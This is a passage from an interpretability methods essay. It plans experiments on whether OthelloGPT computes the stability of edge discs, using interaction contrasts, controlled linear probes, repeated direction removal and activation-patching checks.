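| Sum of detectors for a1 and b1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| a1 and b1 are both mine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b1 is stable | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

If latents 917 and 850 detect occupied corners, as their published scores suggest, they should resemble the first row. For latent 917, the corner is square 7, its neighbours are squares 6 and 15, and the squares that must be empty are 5 and 23.

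A detector for "both mine" also has a positive interaction, but it is easy to tell apart from a stability detector. Every disc switches between "mine" and "yours" when the turn passes, so if a1 and b1 both hold black discs, the "both mine" detector would alternate between on and off with each move, while a signal for the stability of b1 should stay on.

The experiment needs only a modest sample. With $n$ boards of each combination and a signal whose standard deviation within each combination is $\sigma$, the standard error of $I$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma = 1$, 400 boards of each combination give a standard error of 0.05. Each board should come from a different game, because successive boards in a game are nearly the same.

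The experiment should test more than the published latents, since the network could represent stability in a way that no single unit reflects. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) gives an example from a recurrent network trained on several cognitive tasks. Removing the neurons that seemed most specialised for one of two tasks gave a score of 0 for selective damage. Removing subspaces gave a score of 0.37 when they were found by rotation and 0.47 when they were found by more general linear maps.

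The experimenter should therefore apply the same formula to the whole residual stream, replacing each average $\bar p$ with the average activation vector. The resulting vector $v$ is the best candidate for a stability direction. A difference of averages always produces some vector, so the experimenter should estimate $v$ from half of the games and check that the activations along it still have a positive interaction in the other half. They should do this for every layer, because the network might not compute stability until layer 3.

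### Thresholds and legal moves

A latent's ReLU can create an interaction that is absent from its input. Suppose the input is 1 for mine–mine, 0 for each mismatched combination and −1 for yours–yours. This is a sum of two detectors, with $I = 0$. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the interaction of the output is 0.5. This interaction would come from the autoencoder, not OthelloGPT. The latent's input before the ReLU is a linear function of the residual stream, so any interaction there must already exist in the network's activations.

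Legal moves are a more serious problem. If a1 is mine, b1 is yours and c1 is empty, I can play c1. The network has to represent this move to do its job, and Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 can tell legal moves from illegal ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $\ell$ be 1 if the discs on a1 and b1 make c1 a legal move and 0 otherwise. Then

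$$a - b - 4\ell$$

is 0 for both matching combinations and −2 for both mismatched ones. A direction that mixes two colour signals with a legal-move signal would therefore look exactly like a stability direction.

A second set of boards avoids this. In these, c1 holds a disc of the opposite colour to b1, and d1 and e1 are empty. The row makes d1 a legal move for me if b1 is mine but not if b1 is yours, whoever owns the corner. Legality and the owner of c1 both depend only on b1, so they cancel out of $I$.

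The stability of b1 still depends on whether it matches the corner disc in color. If White holds a1 and c1 and Black holds b1, Black can play d1 and flip c1, and White can then play e1 and flip b1, c1 and d1. But if White holds a1 and b1, no sequence of moves can flip b1. If a signal shows a positive interaction on the original boards but none on these boards, it tracks whether a single move can flip b1, which is a simpler property than stability.

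### Other corners and full edges

A neuron that detects only whether a1 and b1 have the same colour would pass all of these tests. It might implement one of many local rules, like those Lin and colleagues found for flipped discs, and have no connection to the other ways b1 can be safe.

When the top row is full, no player can place another disc in it, so b1 is stable in all four colour combinations. A stability signal should be high in all of them, with an interaction near zero, while a colour-match detector should keep its positive interaction. b1 is also stable when a1 is empty but an unbroken run of discs in b1's colour reaches it from the far corner, h1. A signal for b1's stability should be on here too.

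The board has four corners with two edge neighbours each, so the experimenter can repeat the contrast for eight pairs of squares. The network may well use a different direction for each pair, just as it has different directions for "b1 is mine" and "c1 is mine". That would not be evidence against a stability feature for b1, which only requires that b1's own signal respond to every route to safety. If the eight directions also share structure, so that seven of them can be used to predict the eighth, the network probably has a general way of representing stability and not just a list of local rules.

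### Matching the boards

All comparisons should use boards with the same move number, and so the same total number of discs, since each move adds one. The number of discs each player has and the number on the edge can still vary, and latents 108 and 349 may track the number on the edge. The four colour combinations should therefore have the same distribution of both counts. It would also be sensible to leave out boards where the last move landed on the top row or flipped a disc there, since OthelloGPT has separate signals for recent moves and flips.

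Saha and colleagues trained their subspaces for vision and language models on *minimal pairs*, inputs that differ in one property and share another, such as two photographs of one scene in different artistic styles. Perfect minimal pairs are rare in Othello because every position must come from a legal game, and positions that differ in who owns b1 usually differ on other squares too. But random games take very little compute to generate, so the experimenter can search millions of them for close matches.

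### Probes that learn the rule themselves

A probe trained to predict stability might work out the answer from the colours of the two discs, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured a related problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained the same kind of probe on a *control task* in which every word had a random tag. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising the tags. They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

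| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was hardly more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise nearly everything.

On the balanced boards, a linear probe can hardly score well for stability unless the network itself represents stability. Suppose the network represents only the owners of a1 and b1. The probe's scores on the two matching combinations, measured from their midpoint, are then some number and its negative, and the same is true of the two mismatched combinations. Each comparison in which a matching board scores higher than a mismatched one is offset by another in which a matching board scores lower, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever weights the probe learns. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether the owners match and reach an AUROC of 1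 on the same activations, so the experiment should use only linear probes.

Even a linear probe needs controls, because networks mix their inputs in many non-linear ways. Shi and colleagues note that a wide range of functions can be read linearly from untrained networks. They cite a chess study in which probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number. One control is to run the colour-match contrast on an OthelloGPT with random weights. Another is to train the same probe to detect whether a1 matches the colour of a distant square, such as g5, when the match has no bearing on whether either disc is safe. If the probe reads this match as well as the one between a1 and b1, the network has no special signal for stability.

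*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position in the chain of reasoning, which is comparable to the move number in Othello. One gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. A stability probe trained on real labels should show a similar advantage over one trained on labels shuffled among boards with the same move number.

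A probe can score high on a control task without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the representation doesn't encode the random labels. OthelloGPT represents the last move, so a probe could easily learn a random label for each of the 60 possible last moves.

### Removing and swapping the corner

If the contrast finds a signal, the experimenter next tests whether the network computes it from the corner. The experimenter removes information about who owns a1, but not b1, from the residual stream at an early layer, then measures the interaction in later layers. Repeating this at each layer shows where the calculation happens.

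Deleting the direction that a probe reads may not remove the corner from the network. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and removed the direction that a probe used to read the answer. A new probe trained on the altered activations was just as accurate as the old one. In one network the accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The new probes worked because a network can store the same information more than once. If the activations are $(y, y)$, deleting the first number stops a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second.

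Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or a fixed limit was reached. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy margin over chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace reduced that margin by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Stopping at one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion that the networks didn't need the information.

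For OthelloGPT, the experimenter should keep removing information about who owns a1 until a new probe can't predict it, then check that probes for b1 and other nearby squares still work. Attention heads could also copy this information from an earlier move, so the experimenter has to remove it at every position in the move sequence since someone played on a1, and repeat the check in later layers.

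Swapping the owner is more informative than removing it. The experimenter changes a1 from "yours" to "mine" in the early layers and leaves b1 alone. A sum of single-square detectors would shift by the same amount whoever owns b1, whereas a stability signal should rise if b1 is mine and fall if b1 is yours. The swap therefore uses an intervention to test the same interaction that the contrast measures observationally.

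### Restoring the signal and finding what reads it

A signal that depends on the corner could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Testing this requires a behaviour that stability might affect. Stability doesn't affect which moves are legal, so the best candidate is how the network keeps track of disc colours.

To test this directly, an experimenter could take a game in which b1 is about to flip and raise its stability signal before the move that flips it. If later layers rely on the signal, a probe for b1 should output the old owner more often after the flip, and some of the predicted legal moves should be wrong as a result. The experimenter should also look for attention heads at later positions that read the stability direction. Controls could include raising the stability signal of a distant square or making a change of the same size in a random direction.

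The restoration test combines this with the removal of the corner. Suppose that removing the information about who owns a1 makes the network worse at tracking a stable disc on b1. The experimenter repeats the removal, but restores the stability signal to its normal value just after the layer that computes it. If tracking recovers while a new probe still can't read the owner of a1, later layers must be able to use stability as a single quantity.

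The test should use $v$ with the owner directions of a1, b1 and c1 removed, because otherwise restoring "stability" might only restore the colours. If nothing is left of $v$, the network has no separate stability direction to restore. The network could still compute a stability signal that overlaps completely with the colours, but this method couldn't isolate its effect.

Changing how the network is trained could also test whether the signal is useful. Rofin and colleagues used *myopic training* on some networks, which stops the loss at one position from influencing what the network learns to represent at others. This removes the training pressure to prepare information for later moves. If OthelloGPT learns stability because it helps track the board later in the game, myopic training should shrink the interaction, and by more than it lowers the accuracy of ordinary colour probes.

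### What each reading predicts

The table shows what to expect in each of the four situations for a latent that seems to track the stability of b1. "Vector composition" here means that the latent's direction is a sum of colour directions and the network computes nothing further.

| Step | Vector composition | Computed composition | Label-only composition | Mere correlate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure $I$ before the threshold, on both sets of boards | Zero | Positive | Zero | Zero once boards match |
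| Fill the top row | Signal still depends on the separate colours | Signal is high for all four combinations | Corner and edge signals still follow their own squares | Signal follows the stage of the game or the fullness of the edge |
| Remove the colour directions of a1 and b1 from the latent's direction | Little remains | Usually a part remains that tracks stability | Each latent reduces to a single square | Most remains, but does not track stability |
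| Swap the owner of a1 early on | Same shift whoever owns b1 | Direction of the shift depends on who owns b1 | Only the corner signal shifts | No consistent shift |
| Remove the corner, then restore the signal alone | Corner colour returns with it | Tracking recovers without the corner colour, if later layers use stability | No separate signal to restore | No recovery specific to b1 |
| Raise the signal before b1 flips | No effect beyond that of changing the colours | b1 keeps its old colour more often, if later layers use stability | No separate signal to raise | No effect specific to b1 |

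Mixed results are possible. A detector for one corner pattern would match the computed composition column in every row except the second. If a network computes stability but stores it along a direction that overlaps with the colours, the third row would show the overlap and the other rows would still indicate a computed feature. If the first four rows fit computed composition but the last two show no effect, OthelloGPT computes stability without using it in any way the experiment can detect.

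The experiment should cover several networks trained from different seeds, because a stability signal in only one of them might be an accident of training.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Adding or restoring a signal can change a network's behaviour even if the network never uses that signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

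$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we take the direction halfway between the first two units and replace the network's activation along it for $x = 1$ with the activation for $x = 5$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The intervention produces exactly the output for $x = 5$, although the direction has no role in the normal calculation.

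They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Replacing the activation along one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the activations of the whole layer slightly increased it. When they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better, with a reduction of 140.7% before this correction and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

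Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They point out that the correction also rejects the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. Without the part that the output weights ignore, replacing the unit's value for $x = 1$ with its value for $x = 5$ produces an output of 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, these effects are facts about how networks distribute information. A direction that fails the correction may therefore still be right, but the dispute gives no reason to trust a successful intervention on its own.

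In Othello, the experiment could be misled by a direction that combines a trace of stability the network doesn't use with a normally inactive part that changes the colour of b1. Raising the signal would then stop b1 from flipping in the network's representation, just as raising a real stability feature would. To reduce this risk, the experimenter should work in the residual stream, use only signal strengths that occur on real boards, and check that replacing the full set of activations with those from a matched board shifts the result the same way.

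### How strong a claim each result supports

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. These are kinds of evidence and not steps that each imply the one before. Applied to stability, they look like this:

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations contain information about stability | A probe beats a prediction based only on the move number and disc counts |
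| L2, accessibility | A given kind of probe can read stability to a stated accuracy | A linear probe succeeds on the balanced boards and beats its controls |
| L3, identification | A particular direction is the network's stability direction | Different games and different routes to safety lead to the same direction |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the original activations | Board tracking survives when a value calculated from the labels replaces the signal |
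| L5, causal deployment | Changing stability affects behaviour by the proposed route | Swapping the corner, restoring the signal and raising it have the predicted effects |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that it was not fitted to | Predictions made in advance hold for new positions and interventions |

Du and colleagues' AUROCs support a claim at L1, but only about their own labels. The colour-match contrast could support claims at L1 and L2 about stability as the rules define it. L3 is hard to establish even with good data, because a stability direction mixed with a little of the corner direction might pass most of the same tests as a pure one.

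Joshi and colleagues warn against stating results at a higher level than the evidence allows. For example, an intervention that makes a language model refuse a request does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. Likewise, an intervention on b1 in random games would show an effect only in those games. To reach L6, the experimenter could fit the stability direction using only boards where a1 protects b1, write down a prediction for boards where a run of discs from h1 protects it instead, and then repeat the interventions on those boards.
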